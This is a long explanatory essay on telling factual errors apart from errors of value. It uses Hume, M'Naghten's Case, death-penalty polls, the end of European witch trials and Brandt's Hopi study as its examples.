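# Values that rest on false beliefs, and how to tell a factual error from an error of value

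## Facts, values and what it means for one to rest on the other

A factual belief is a belief about how the world is, such as the belief that crabs feel pain. A value is what a person cares about or holds to be good, right or wrong. In ordinary argument, people defend their values with factual claims, such as that hanging deters murderers, that fish feel nothing, or that God forbids a certain marriage. When such a claim turns out to be false, it is an open question whether the person should give up the value too. Another question is how an observer can tell whether someone who behaves badly has the facts wrong or cares about the wrong things.

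Take a woman who wants to give penicillin to her sister, who has pneumonia. She wants her sister to live, and she wants that for its own sake, which makes it a final value (some writers say "terminal value"). She wants to give the penicillin only because she believes it will cure the pneumonia, so the penicillin has instrumental value for her. English uses the same verb, "want", for both. The example comes from the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which also puts it into numbers. Let the utility *U* of an outcome be 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies, and let the woman believe that the chance of survival is 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

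EU(*a*) = Σ *U*(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*), summed over the outcomes *o*,

which comes to 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. Everything she values for its own sake is in *U* and everything she believes is in P. Penicillin does not appear in *U* at all. If she came to think that the drug made pneumonia worse, so that the two chances changed places, she would fight to keep it away from her sister, and *U* would be exactly what it was before.

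A final value can be outweighed. The woman would let her sister die if saving her would destroy the Earth, but she would still have valued her sister's life for its own sake. People also do not keep their final values separate from their instrumental ones. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of conviction, though for most people the first depends on a belief about what gun bans do. Two people who both want fewer killings and disagree only about that belief can easily think each other evil. Their choices will not always reveal whether they differ in beliefs or in values, because different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to the statistician Leonard Savage.

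A value *rests on* a belief when the belief is part of what supports the value now. A belief that was there at the start may no longer support it. A man may take up swimming because a doctor told him it would cure his back, come to love it, and happily keep swimming after learning that it does nothing for backs.

### Hume's two conditions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic account of how a false belief can spoil a desire in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He uses "passion" to cover desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and hope. He argues that reasoning either works out how ideas relate to each other, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. Neither moves a person to act unless they already care about one of the things it connects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants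 to pay a debt, and if he didn't care about the debt, the sum would not move him to act. So reason directs an impulse that comes from elsewhere. Since only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, reason by itself cannot oppose a passion either.

Hume then argues that a passion cannot be true or false. A judgement can be false because it represents something and may misrepresent it, but he thinks a passion represents nothing. In this respect, being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can therefore conflict with reason only through a judgement that accompanies it. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not bring about the end. Even then, Hume says, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." Where neither fault is present, the passion is not contrary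 to reason. In his notorious example, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger has made no mistake of reason.

The comparison with thirst is doubtful. Anger is nearly always anger at someone for something, and it is hard to describe any particular passion without saying what it is about. If so, a great many passions involve factual suppositions, and Hume's first condition applies to more of them than his examples suggest.

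Hume also claims that a passion stops as soon as a person sees that the belief behind it is false. If he longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, the longing ends when he is convinced that it does not. This may be true of fruit, but it seems false of someone who knows a spider is harmless and still cannot stay in the room. Hume could answer that such a fear never rested on a belief about danger, or no longer does, but that would make his claim close to a definition, and it would no longer predict what happens when someone learns the truth.

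Hume's argument shows at most that reasoning cannot prove a final value mistaken when the person who holds it has all the facts right. It doesn't rule out condemning that value. In an appendix to his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argues that the crime of ingratitude lies in the sentiment of blame that the whole set of circumstances arouses in an onlooker, and not in any particular fact of the situation. On that view, we can deplore and oppose the man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger, without being able to show him an error. Other philosophers think values can be mistaken in a stronger sense, and the dispute is unsettled. In the twentieth century, Richard Brandt tried a middle course, proposing that people keep the desires that survive full information.

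### Three ways of resting

The most familiar way for a value to rest on a belief is as a means to an end. Someone might favour harsh punishment because they believe it deters crime. If it does not, they should give up their support so far as deterrence was the reason for it. Hume writes that actions willed only as means "must become indifferent to me" once I learn that they do not work. The person still wants less crime, and now has reason to look for another way to reduce it.

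A belief can also supply the case to which a principle applies. For example, if a creature suffers, and one should not make creatures suffer, then one should spare it. The belief that it suffers would not support this conclusion without the principle. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik (2019) makes the same point about comparisons between societies. Knowing that people in one society are healthier, freer and better educated than in another does not establish that it is better in any respect, unless one also judges that health, freedom and education are good. Because everybody accepts that judgement, nobody states it, and the conclusion seems to follow from the facts alone.

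The principle itself requires sparing the crab, and not as a means to some further goal. If crabs turn out to feel nothing, the principle is unchanged but no longer applies to them, and nothing has to replace sparing them. Conversely, if evidence shows pain in an animal that people had thought unable to feel it, a principle they already held applies to that animal too. An outsider who saw only the change in conduct might well think that they had acquired a new value.

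Hume's fruit is an example of this kind of case, but his two conditions do not quite describe it. He is wrong about what the fruit is like; the fruit exists, and he is not using it to get something else.

The third possibility is that the value supposes that the valued thing exists, as when someone devotes a life to serving a god. If the believer served in order to reach heaven, the service was a means. If the believer served because one ought to be grateful to benefactors, and took the god to be the greatest of them, the service applied a principle that still holds for human benefactors. But a believer may love the god for its own sake. Once that believer learns that the god does not exist, there is no further end to pursue by other means and no general principle to apply to other cases. The service should stop, since there is nobody to receive it, but the correction alone does not determine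 what the person ought to care about afterwards.

A single attitude can rest on several beliefs, and partly on none. In *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, the criminologists Radelet and Akers (1996) separate two grounds on which Americans support executing murderers. One is desert, the view that murderers should suffer for what they did and that life in prison is not enough. No study could show that view to be correct or incorrect. The other is deterrence, which researchers can investigate. Radelet and Akers asked 70 present and former presidents of three American criminological societies whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, and 67 replied. Nearly 84% said it does not, compared with 41% of the public in 1991.

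### The supposition test and the correction test

When someone's conduct seems wrong, an observer can apply the supposition test by asking whether the conduct would be acceptable if the person's belief were true. If it would be, the person has probably made a factual error, sharing the observer's values but acting badly because of a false belief. If it would not be, the person has made an error of value, or at least holds different values from the observer, and the difference would remain even if the person had the facts right.

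English law has had an official version of this test since the House of Lords' *M'Naghten's Case* in 1843. In January, Daniel M'Naghten fatally shot Edward Drummond in the back. Medical witnesses testified that M'Naghten suffered from morbid delusions, and the jury found him not guilty on the ground of insanity. The Lords debated the verdict and then put five questions about the law to the judges. The best-known part of the judges' reply concerns a defendant who, from disease of the mind, did not know what he was doing or did not know that it was wrong. The narrower fourth question was whether an insane delusion about the facts excuses a person who commits an offence because of it.

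All the judges but one gave a joint answer. They considered a man who had a partial delusion but was otherwise sane, and said that the law must treat him as it would if the facts were as he imagined them. For example, if his delusion makes him believe that another man is trying to kill him, and he kills that man in what he takes to be self-defence, they said he should escape punishment, because the law would let him do it if he were right. If his delusion makes him believe that someone has badly injured his character and fortune, and he kills that person in revenge, he is liable to punishment, because nobody may kill for that reason even when the injury is real.

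The judges assumed that the avenger's injury was real, but not that such an injury deserves death. The test works only with that restriction. "He ruined me, so he had it coming" contains a factual belief and a value, and assuming both to be true would decide the case in his favor. The judges also applied the law of the land rather than anyone's private conscience, so their version of the test detects departures from the values in the law.

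Their answer depends heavily on the assumption that the delusion is partial, but the medical witnesses at M'Naghten's trial described a delusion that carried a man beyond his own control and left him with no perception of right and wrong. If a false belief does that much damage, an observer who assumes the belief is true is still not in the deluded man's position. Legal and medical writers later criticised the M'Naghten rules as a whole, and many American states rejected them.

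The correction test is to correct a belief, change nothing else, and see whether the person's attitude or conduct changes. If it does, it rested on that belief; otherwise, it rested on something else.

The judges' own examples show that the supposition test and the correction test are different tests. Their two killers get opposite results on the supposition test but presumably the same result on the correction test, because either man would have no reason left to kill if he were convinced in time that nobody had attacked or injured him. The avenger's act rests on a false belief as much as the self-defender's does, but it also expresses a value that the law rejects.

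The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a man shoots his neighbour's dog and explains that it was about to attack a child. If that had been true, most people would have approved. But suppose he would have shot the dog even if someone had shown him beforehand that it was on a chain. His belief then made the act look decent but did not cause it. The supposition test shows whether an observer shares the values that the stated belief would call for. Only the correction test can show whether the attitude rests on that belief, and an observer who skips it will judge people with convenient beliefs too leniently.

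### Asking people about the death penalty

The correction test is hard to carry out because researchers can seldom change one belief without changing anything else, but they can ask people to imagine the correction. Researchers have done this in surveys on capital punishment for decades. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) questioned 500 residents of northern California, of whom 58.8% favoured the death penalty, 30.8% opposed it and 10.4% were undecided. The respondents knew little about the relevant facts, and they indicated that their attitude would stay the same if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong.

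National poll results are less one-sided. Radelet and Akers report that the polling firm Gallup twice asked people to suppose that the death penalty does not deter murder, and once offered them life imprisonment without parole as an alternative. Gallup (2004) asked the deterrence question again, this time reporting the answers of people who believed in deterrence. In a December 2003 poll, summarised in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Americans More Skeptical of Any Deterrent Effect of Death Penalty* (2025), Harris asked instead about the conviction of innocent people.

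| Poll | What respondents had to suppose | Support before | Support under the supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1986 | No deterrent effect | 70% | 51% |
| Gallup, 1991 | No deterrent effect | 76% | 52% |
| Gallup, 1991 | Life without parole is available | 76% | 53% |
| Harris, 2003 | Many innocent people are convicted of murder | 69% | 37% |
| Gallup, 2004 (366 believers in deterrence) | No deterrent effect | not given | 69% |

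Radelet and Akers conclude from the 1986 and 1991 figures that belief in deterrence is a major foundation of support for the death penalty, while Gallup concluded from similar figures in 2004 that deterrence has only a modest effect. In 1991, about a third of supporters no longer favored the death penalty when asked to suppose that it did not deter. In 2004, 28% of those who believed in deterrence said they would be opposed without it, though some of them may have been opposed already. Zeisel and Gallup (1989), in *Death Penalty Sentiment in the United States*, also found that about a third of supporters might change their view if they were convinced that the death penalty did not deter and if life without parole were the alternative. They judged that people's views depend mainly on moral rather than utilitarian considerations. That seems right for most supporters, by their own account, but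 not for a large minority. The Harris result suggests that more of them would change their view over the execution of innocents than over the murder rate.

We can check some of this without hypotheticals. In the Harris poll, 69% of respondents supported the death penalty and only 41% believed that it deters crime. Even if every believer was a supporter, at least 28% of the public, or two in five supporters, supported it without that belief. Their support cannot rest on deterrence. The trend over time is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, and it is not a clean correction test, because much besides this belief changed over those years. Belief in deterrence fell from about 60% in the mid-1980s to 51% in 1991, while support rose. Later both declined. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Gallup Poll Finds Decreased Support for Death Penalty* reports that by May 2004, 62% denied that the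 death penalty deters, and its *Gallup Poll Finds Decline in Support for the Death Penalty* puts support at 66% by that autumn.

The hypothetical answers are weak evidence. A respondent who is sure that executions deter may not seriously imagine that they don't, and may just repeat a present opinion. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found a related fault in questions like "would this make you more or less supportive?", which people often answer by reporting how much they support the thing rather than how much their support would change. They recommend asking what the person's attitude would be if the information were different. Gallup's wording, "Would you favor or oppose the death penalty?", is fairly close to that, so the criticism counts less against Gallup's figures than against surveys that ask people directly whether a fact would influence them.

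People may also not know what their attitudes rest on. Ellsworth and Ross found that respondents tended to endorse every reason that agreed with their position. In the same survey, 82% of supporters but only 3.1% of opponents agreed that capital punishment is needed to show criminals that the country means business. Radelet and Akers cite that gap as a sign of how much deterrence matters to supporters. Ellsworth and Ross drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the general pattern. They suggested that the attitude may be an emotional expression of a person's ideological self-image, and that people collect the reasons afterwards. The gap is consistent with both explanations. A decade later, in *Hardening of the Attitudes*, Gross and Ellsworth (1994) were still asking for more research on the emotional side of the attitude and on how people compare the death penalty with specific alternatives.

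Even a perfectly candid and self-aware respondent could mislead a pollster who tests one belief at a time. Suppose a woman supports executions because she thinks they deter crime and because she thinks murderers would otherwise be free in a few years, and either belief would be enough for her. If the pollster asked her to give up either belief alone, she would still support executions, so the pollster would record her support as independent of the facts. Yet she would stop supporting them if she gave up both beliefs at once.

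## Executing witches: a practice explained by a belief

Pollsters can only ask people to imagine losing a belief, but educated Europeans actually stopped believing in witchcraft. In roughly the same period, their courts stopped executing people for it. The obvious explanation is that judges no longer believed in witches.

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis gave a well-known version of this explanation in *Mere Christianity* (1952). A man had objected to his view that people everywhere recognise much the same moral law, pointing out that the English were putting witches to death three hundred years earlier. Lewis replied that we don't execute witches because we don't believe there are any. If we really thought that some people had sold themselves to the devil and were using the powers he gave them to kill their neighbours or drive them mad, we would agree that they deserved death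 if anyone did. Lewis granted that giving up the belief may be a great advance in knowledge, but he saw no moral advance in not executing witches when we don't believe they exist. He compared this to a man who stops setting mousetraps because he believes there are no mice in his house, which doesn't make him humane.

Lewis believed in moral progress but denied that the end of witch executions was an example of it. In his reply, he claims that we don't execute witches because we don't believe in them, and that we would approve of the old penalty if we shared the old belief. The correction test bears on the first claim and the supposition test on the second, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other.

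### If magic were real

The crime of witchcraft had two parts, as the historian Brian Levack explains in 15 Minute History's *Witch Hunting in Early Modern Europe*. One was harmful magic, such as causing an illness, a death or a hailstorm that destroyed crops. The other was worship of the Devil, which began with a face-to-face pact. Villagers who accused a neighbour cared almost entirely about the harm. Judges who had studied at a university or read treatises on witchcraft usually added the charge of a pact.

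If the villagers were right that some people killed their neighbours by magic, those people would be murderers, and a society that punishes murderers should punish them too. Whether it should execute them depends on one's view of executing murderers in general, which is why Lewis wrote "if anyone". Even though magic does not work, a few of the accused were not wholly innocent, because an attempt to kill is wrong even when the method cannot succeed. Levack says that some people believed they had magical powers and cast spells to hurt others, among them poor old women whose neighbours shunned them and who had no other way to defend themselves.

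Burning, the usual method of execution, is harder to defend. If a woman has killed by magic, that may justify executing her, but not making her die in agony.

Suppose that a woman really has made a pact with the Devil but has harmed nobody. Anyone who thinks that people should be free to worship as they like will say that the court should leave her alone. A judge who wants to burn her may disagree about values, or only about the danger she poses. Prosecutors believed that a vast demonic conspiracy was going to bring down Christendom, and if they were right, she resembles a soldier who has enlisted with the enemy but not yet fired a shot. Lewis seems to have pictured witches in the same way, since he called them "quislings", after the Norwegian politician who collaborated with the Nazi occupiers. The judge may share our values if he would punish her for joining the conspiracy, but he probably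 does not if he would punish her for the blasphemy alone.

French law suggests that the blasphemy was treated as a crime in its own right. In July 1682, after a poisoning scandal that had reached the nobility, Louis XIV issued an edict on magicians and poisoners, which Bouliau (2016) goes through article by article in *Sorcellerie et sodomie en Languedoc (1485-1791)*. Eight of its eleven articles deal with poison. The edict describes magic as "pretended" and fortune-tellers as impostors, but its third article keeps the death penalty for anyone who adds impiety and sacrilege to superstition under the pretext of magic. *The End Of Magic* (Mollenauer, 2005) says that the crown decriminalised magic and went on prosecuting "so-called magicians". The king's ministers had apparently stopped believing in magic but kept the death penalty for part of what witches had supposedly done, so this penalty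 did not rest on a belief in magic. It may have rested on another belief, for example that God punishes kingdoms that tolerate sacrilege.

The case for torturing suspected witches depended on more than a belief in magic. Interrogators crushed suspects' thumbs and legs or hung them by the wrists until they confessed, then tortured them again for the names of others they had seen at the sabbath, the witches' supposed gathering. A single hunt could kill hundreds of people because suspects named accomplices. Someone who would refuse to torture a suspected poisoner has no reason to torture a suspected witch just because magic is real. If the conspiracy is real as well, there is an argument for torture, much like the one people make about terrorists with a hidden bomb, but it works only if torture produces the truth. The judges wrongly thought it did, because they were sure of the suspect's guilt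 beforehand and each forced confession seemed to confirm it.

Lewis skips this problem by imagining witches whose guilt we already know. Believing in witches is no reason to think that a particular old woman is one, and magic makes guilt unusually hard to establish. The historian Jan Machielsen points out in *Bad Reasons* (2021) that a killing by witchcraft left no crime scene or murder weapon. A judge who believed in magic and cared about sparing the innocent therefore had reason to be more careful than in an ordinary murder trial, but many judges were far less careful. A judge might say that a secret crime calls for harsher methods, but he would still have to explain why he was willing to make so many mistakes at the expense of the accused. That willingness is at least partly a fault in his values, and it would be a fault even if witches existed.

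### Judges who still believed

About 100,000 people stood trial for witchcraft in Europe between 1450 and 1750, most of them women, and courts executed about half of them. Levack gives lawyers most of the credit for ending the trials. They came to realise that courts had executed innocent people on flimsy evidence or confessions made under torture. Most of these lawyers still thought witchcraft was possible, but concluded that nobody could prove it in court.

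The French philosopher Malebranche held a similar combination of views in 1674. According to *Why Did Witch Trials Cease?* (Scarre 1987), he thought that a true witch deserves death but that most people who believe they are witches are deluded and should be treated as insane. He still believed in witches and would have agreed with Lewis about what they deserve, yet his view would have ended nearly all the executions. Unlike the man in Lewis's analogy who sets no mousetraps because he believes there are no mice, these men still thought there might be witches. They opposed the executions because they had looked at who was being executed.

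The dates fit this account fairly well. The last executions and trials in the table come from the University of Oregon's *The End of Witchcraft Prosecution*. The Parlement of Paris was the high court for northern and central France.

| Jurisdiction | Last execution | Last trial | Change in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parlement of Paris | 1625 | 1693 | 1682 |
| England | 1684 | 1717 | 1735 |
| Scotland | 1706 | 1727 | 1735 |

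The last execution in the Paris court's territory came 57 years before the edict. The historian Alfred Soman, who worked through the court's criminal archives, found that the court was restraining indiscriminate witch-hunting as early as 1588, despite defiance from local prosecutors. In England, a court convicted Jane Wenham of witchcraft in 1712, but she received a pardon, as The Arts Desk recounts. The Witchcraft Act of 1735 abolished the crime and made it an offence to pretend to have magical powers.

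Elsewhere in France, witchcraft prosecutions continued after 1682. Campos (2021) argues that Normandy's high court kept trying people for witchcraft partly to defend its independence from the king. In Languedoc in 1686, a royal prosecutor was still accusing women of making hail and fog by agreement with the demon.

Yet an official could test a particular accusation without settling whether the Devil existed. In 1681, several girls from a village near Toulouse began having fits, and people thought they were possessed. The high court sent two doctors, François Bayle and Henri Grangeron. As Bouliau relates, they and the clergy first arranged a sham exorcism, with a lay brother dressed as a priest, river water instead of holy water, and a treatise on magic instead of the prayer book. One girl shook and sobbed during the sham, but stayed calm when a real priest then performed the real rite under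 his breath. The doctors reported that they found no proof of witchcraft or possession in the girls' fits.

Some historians think disbelief played a larger part. In a 2009 article whose abstract appears in Outside the Beltway's *Academic Article Title of the Day*, Edward Bever argues that the trials ended because the elite first doubted how great a threat witches posed and then stopped believing in magic altogether. The two accounts may partly explain different events. Doubts about proof can explain why executions became rare while many judges still believed in witches, and disbelief can explain why lawmakers later abolished the crime of witchcraft and did not bring it back. In 1768, John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, complained in his diary that most learned men in Europe had dismissed witches as old wives' fables.

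If Levack is right, Lewis picked the wrong belief, but the change could still have been a change in factual belief. The lawyers would always have thought it wrong to execute an innocent woman, and they would have learned that their methods could not tell her from a guilty one. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee, who attacked the trials in 1631, denounced false confessions and feared for the souls of people whom torture had forced to lie. Neither concern was new to Christians. He seems to have learned how often the courts were wrong from hearing the confessions of people condemned as witches.

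The arguments against witchcraft were old, which is a problem for this reading. Duni (2016), in *Doubting Witchcraft*, finds serious doubts about the theory of diabolical witchcraft from its first formulation early in the fifteenth century, and Machielsen notes that the arguments people found persuasive in 1718 had been around for a long time. Something besides new information must have made people listen, and Machielsen thinks it was largely snobbery. The evidence for witchcraft came from poor, uneducated old women, and educated men increasingly defined themselves by laughing at what such people believed. That would still be a change of belief, though for a rather bad reason. Alternatively, judges may have come to care more about the people in front of them, which would be some moral advance. The historical evidence does not rule this out, since a judge who cares more about mistakes will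 also look harder for them.

Lewis was writing about why "we" do not execute witches, and for a reader in 1952 the reason may well have been disbelief in witchcraft, whatever reasons judges had for stopping the executions. But disbelief is no longer the only reason in Britain, which abolished the death penalty for murder in the 1960s. If British courts became convinced that someone had killed by magic, they would send the killer to prison.

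### Believers who do not kill

Belief in witchcraft is still very common. *Witchcraft beliefs around the world* (Gershman, 2022) used surveys of more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories between 2008 and 2017. An average of 43% believed that certain people can cast curses or spells that cause bad things to happen, with shares ranging from 9% in Sweden to 90% in Tunisia. That is close to a billion adults, not counting India or China, which the surveys left out. The question also mentioned the evil eye, so some who said yes may have been thinking of envious looks rather than spells.

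Killings are far rarer. The UN human rights office's *Study on the situation of the violations and abuses of human rights* (OHCHR, 2023) gives a figure of at least 20,000 reported victims in 60 countries between 2009 and 2019. This includes survivors, as well as victims of ritual attacks, in which the attackers may want body parts for magic. Even if every victim had died because of an accusation, that would be about 2,000 deaths a year, or two for every million believers in Gershman's sample. The study and the sample do not cover the same set of countries, and many cases go unreported. But even if the real number were ten times higher, almost no believers would be killers.

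The UN's policy depends on the distinction between believing in witchcraft and harming people because of that belief. Human Rights Council resolution 47/8, whose draft is titled *Elimination of harmful practices related to accusations of witchcraft and ritual attacks* (2021), concerns the harmful practices. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR), international law protects the belief itself, and states may restrict only its harmful manifestations.

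In some places the killings are frequent enough to look like a pattern. In Malawi, according to Mail & Guardian's *Malawi faces “ticking time bomb” as witchcraft killings and impunity rise* (2026), a network of older people's organisations counted 22 elderly people killed over witchcraft accusations in 2025 and another 11 in early 2026. In 2023, three grandsons beat 78-year-old Eliza Supuni to death with metal bars and stones after a relative died during a caesarean section. Malawi's law does not recognise witchcraft and makes accusing anyone of it a crime, but the authorities rarely enforce the law, and police officers often share the belief. In March 2023, the network said that none of the 72 killings in the previous two years had led to a completed trial. allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026) reports that an elderly couple in Namibia told the police in 2025 that their grandson was threatening to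 kill them as witches. The police ignored them, and the couple died before a court could issue a protection order.

The belief explains a good deal about such killings. Without it, nobody would have blamed Supuni for a death in an operating theatre. But it does not explain why her grandsons killed her, since so many people with the same belief kill nobody. Impunity is probably part of the explanation, and greed may be too. OHCHR says that many accusations are economically and personally motivated, and that childless widows are vulnerable where their land would pass to a husband's other sons or nearest male relative. A relative who accuses a widow because he wants her land might just look for another excuse if he were persuaded that magic is unreal.

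Belief in witchcraft was much more widespread in early modern Europe, but there too it does not explain where and when people were executed. About 50,000 people were executed over three centuries, an average of fewer than 170 a year across the continent, but the lands of the Prince-Bishop of Eichstätt in Germany had 274 executions in 1629 alone. Levack attributes such differences to how far the authorities allowed torture, to social and economic hardship, and to how strongly people believed in the sabbath, a gathering of witches at night. The details of a belief can matter more than the belief in witches itself. A judge who thought that a woman accused of killing a neighbour's cow had also met other witches at the sabbath had a reason to torture her for their names, while the neighbour suspected only her. *Witch Trials*, an economic study, instead links the intensity of the trials to competition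 between churches. It also points out that belief in witches was common between 900 and 1400, when Christian authorities would not try anyone for witchcraft, and that in 1258 the pope had to forbid such prosecutions.

Two people may both be sure that the old woman next door has killed a child by magic, and one may attack her while the other goes to the police. They might have the same values and act differently because only the second thinks that the police will come.

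## Hopi children and captured birds: looking for a disagreement about values alone

People who differ only in their values would agree on every fact that bears on an act and still judge it differently, unlike the old woman's two neighbours, who disagreed about the police. Philosophers have been looking for disagreements about values alone since at least the 1940s, mainly because of a dispute over moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks.

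The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral codes vary too much between societies for moral realism to be plausible. Realists reply that many moral disagreements come from ignorance about nonmoral matters. If people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects, their dispute is no more of a problem for realism than a dispute between chemists is for chemistry. A disagreement that remained after every error of fact and reasoning had been corrected would be much harder for realists to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls such disagreements "radical" and reports that realists tend to agree they are the most troublesome kind, but question whether anyone has found one.

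### What a loan meant

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker thought that people had been too quick to see differences in values. Gestalt psychologists held that people understand a thing as part of a whole situation. In a 1939 paper on ethical relativism, Duncker asked whether two societies that judge a practice differently are judging the same practice.

*Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* (Ragsdale, 2003) recounts one of Duncker's examples, lending money at interest. In biblical times this was the sin of usury, but today almost nobody objects to it. Duncker pointed out that borrowers in biblical times were generally in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting their distress. Under capitalism people borrow to make a profit, and it seems fair for the lender to have a share. He concluded that we have "two different meanings of money-lending" rather than two judgements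 of usury. Solomon Asch, another Gestalt psychologist, developed the argument in 1952. He said that relativists need to show that people can judge the identical situation in opposed ways, and he thought they had merely assumed it.

People still despise someone who lends to a desperate family at a ruinous rate, as Duncker would have predicted. But his explanation fits less well with medieval church lawyers' condemnation of interest even on loans to prosperous merchants. Unlike the witchcraft example, the usury example does not require anyone to be mistaken. Ancient critics of usury and modern bankers could both be right about the loans they know, and could apply the same principle to them.

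Ragsdale found something similar when he asked people to rank a list of values by importance and then say what they understood by each one. One person who ranked equality first understood it very differently from another who ranked it last. That fits Duncker's view, but people's attitudes to a value could also shape how they understand it. Someone may describe equality as everyone being forced to live alike because she already dislikes it.

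### Brandt's interviews

The American philosopher Richard Brandt accepted that Duncker and Asch had asked the right question. He complained that anthropologists had recorded many strange customs without learning enough about the beliefs behind them, and had not adequately described a single case that clearly showed an ultimate disagreement of principle. So he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, and published the results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954).

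Hopi children sometimes caught birds and kept them as pets. They tied the birds to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* quotes one of Brandt's informants: "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." *Moral Disagreement* (Caven 2015) gives a fuller account of the study, in which the children also break the animals' bones. The village elders told Brandt they knew about the practice, and they could not see why it bothered him.

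Brandt then looked for a factual belief that would explain their attitude. The elders did not believe that birds feel no pain, a belief that would have let them oppose cruelty without seeing any here. Nor did they believe that the birds would be rewarded after death, which might have made up for their suffering. He asked about other beliefs that could have excused the practice and found none. He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude" between the Hopi and white Americans, and that groups sometimes judge a thing differently "when they have identical beliefs about the objects". In *Ethical Theory* (1959) he was still using the case as evidence of a difference that differing factual beliefs could not explain.

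Caven considers two other explanations and rejects them. Hardship can make people do things they would otherwise condemn, but no shortage of food forced the Hopi to let children torment birds. Self-interest can make people deceive themselves about what is right, but the adults gained only a way to keep the children occupied, and they had many other ways to do that.

Brandt asked the right questions, and most of us would excuse the elders if they had given the answers he was looking for. But two people who both tell an interviewer that birds feel pain may still disagree a good deal about what the birds feel. One may think that a bird on a string suffers as a child would, and the other that it feels brief distress and no dread.

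It is also not quite clear what the elders were approving of. They may not have objected to the children's cruelty because they thought the birds did not matter, or because they thought children grow out of such things and scolding does no good. Caven's account supports the first reading, since the elders apparently saw nothing wrong with the practice, but it would have been useful to know what they thought of a grown man who did the same.

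John Ladd, another philosopher, did fieldwork among the Navaho at about this time. His conclusions about moral disagreement were somewhat more hopeful than Brandt's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*.

### Can an outsider know that the beliefs are the same?

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams attacked Brandt's conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). Her first objection, which revives Duncker's argument, is that every practice has a "situational meaning" for the people who live with it. This meaning includes many factual beliefs about the practice as well as feelings about it. She repeats Duncker's example of a society in which people kill their aged parents. If they think they are sparing their parents a slow and painful death, or giving them a better afterlife, then they are not doing what we would call murdering one's parents.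 An outsider can ask about the beliefs he thinks might matter, as Brandt did, but he can never be sure he has asked about all of them. She thinks this difficulty may be impossible to overcome.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias replied to her in 2008. They think careful observation and interviews can tell us a lot about what other people believe, and that we should judge each study by what it shows. They also argue that her objection counts equally against her own side. If outsiders cannot establish that two societies disagree about values, they cannot establish that the societies agree either, so realists who expect agreement would lose their evidence too. Doris and his co-authors restate the main points in the encyclopedia's article on moral psychology.

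That second reply succeeds against anyone who claims to know that people everywhere share the same basic values. But it produces only a stalemate, which does not help Brandt, because he needed to show that a particular disagreement was real. The first reply matters more for him. Caven supports it by pointing out that people from very different societies have long managed to trade and negotiate, which would be surprising if they could not roughly grasp how others see things. He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Jesse Prinz that if cultures can differ as deeply in their beliefs as Moody-Adams supposes, it would be odd if they never differed in their values.

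Including feelings in the meaning of an act creates another problem. Suppose a visitor feels pity when he sees the bird and an elder feels nothing. If that alone gives the act a different meaning for each of them, then people who value an act differently will nearly always count as judging different acts. No evidence could then count against Duncker's claim, but only because the claim would no longer be about what people believe. For his claim to be interesting, we must be able to describe the difference in meaning without mentioning that one person minds and the other doesn't.

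Moody-Adams's second objection is that Brandt wrote as if "the Hopi" held one view and his readers another. He had interviewed only a few people, and other Hopi may have disapproved of what the children did. He also assumed that his readers would be appalled and that their reaction was typical of their culture. He mentioned letters to the *New York Times* about the suffering of animals in slaughterhouses and factory farms. But many *Times* readers ate the meat without concern, and American parents gave their children pets that they could not look after and that died of neglect.

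Caven answers that Brandt needs only a difference on average, even if some Hopi care more about animals than some white Americans do. That is true, but a few interviews and some letters to a newspaper are a poor way to measure an average. The objection is a good one against comparisons between cultures, but much weaker against the idea that people can agree on the facts and differ in their values, since one elder and one letter-writer would be enough to show that.

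### Studies that measured the beliefs

Besides Brandt, one of Doris and Plakias's main examples is a study by Peng, Doris, Nichols and Stich, in which Americans of mostly European descent and Chinese people living in China read about a town with a history of ethnic conflict. An unidentified member of a minority has committed a murder. The police chief and the judge know that unless they punish someone quickly, rioters will attack the minority, and people will be hurt and killed. They frame an innocent man, Mr Smith, and send him to prison.

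Most of the Americans said the officials had acted wrongly and should be punished. The Chinese participants were significantly more likely to say the officials had done nothing wrong, though some disagreed. The two groups gave much the same answers to factual questions, including whether Mr Smith would suffer in prison and whether the riots would make the minority suffer.

This study improves on Brandt's because everyone judged the same story and the researchers compared both groups' beliefs directly. But participants may have relied on beliefs about things the story leaves out, such as whether the truth will come out and cause a worse riot later. The Chinese participants were also more likely to hold the potential rioters responsible for the framing of Mr Smith. That could reflect a difference in values, or it could partly reflect different beliefs about why officials act as they do.

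Their other main example comes from the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in 1996 that white southerners have a "culture of honor", in which a man is supposed to answer an insult with violence. They wrote to employers across the country in the name of a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight. The victim had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. When the applicant had stolen a car instead, employers in both regions replied with similar sympathy, so southerners were not simply more forgiving of crime.

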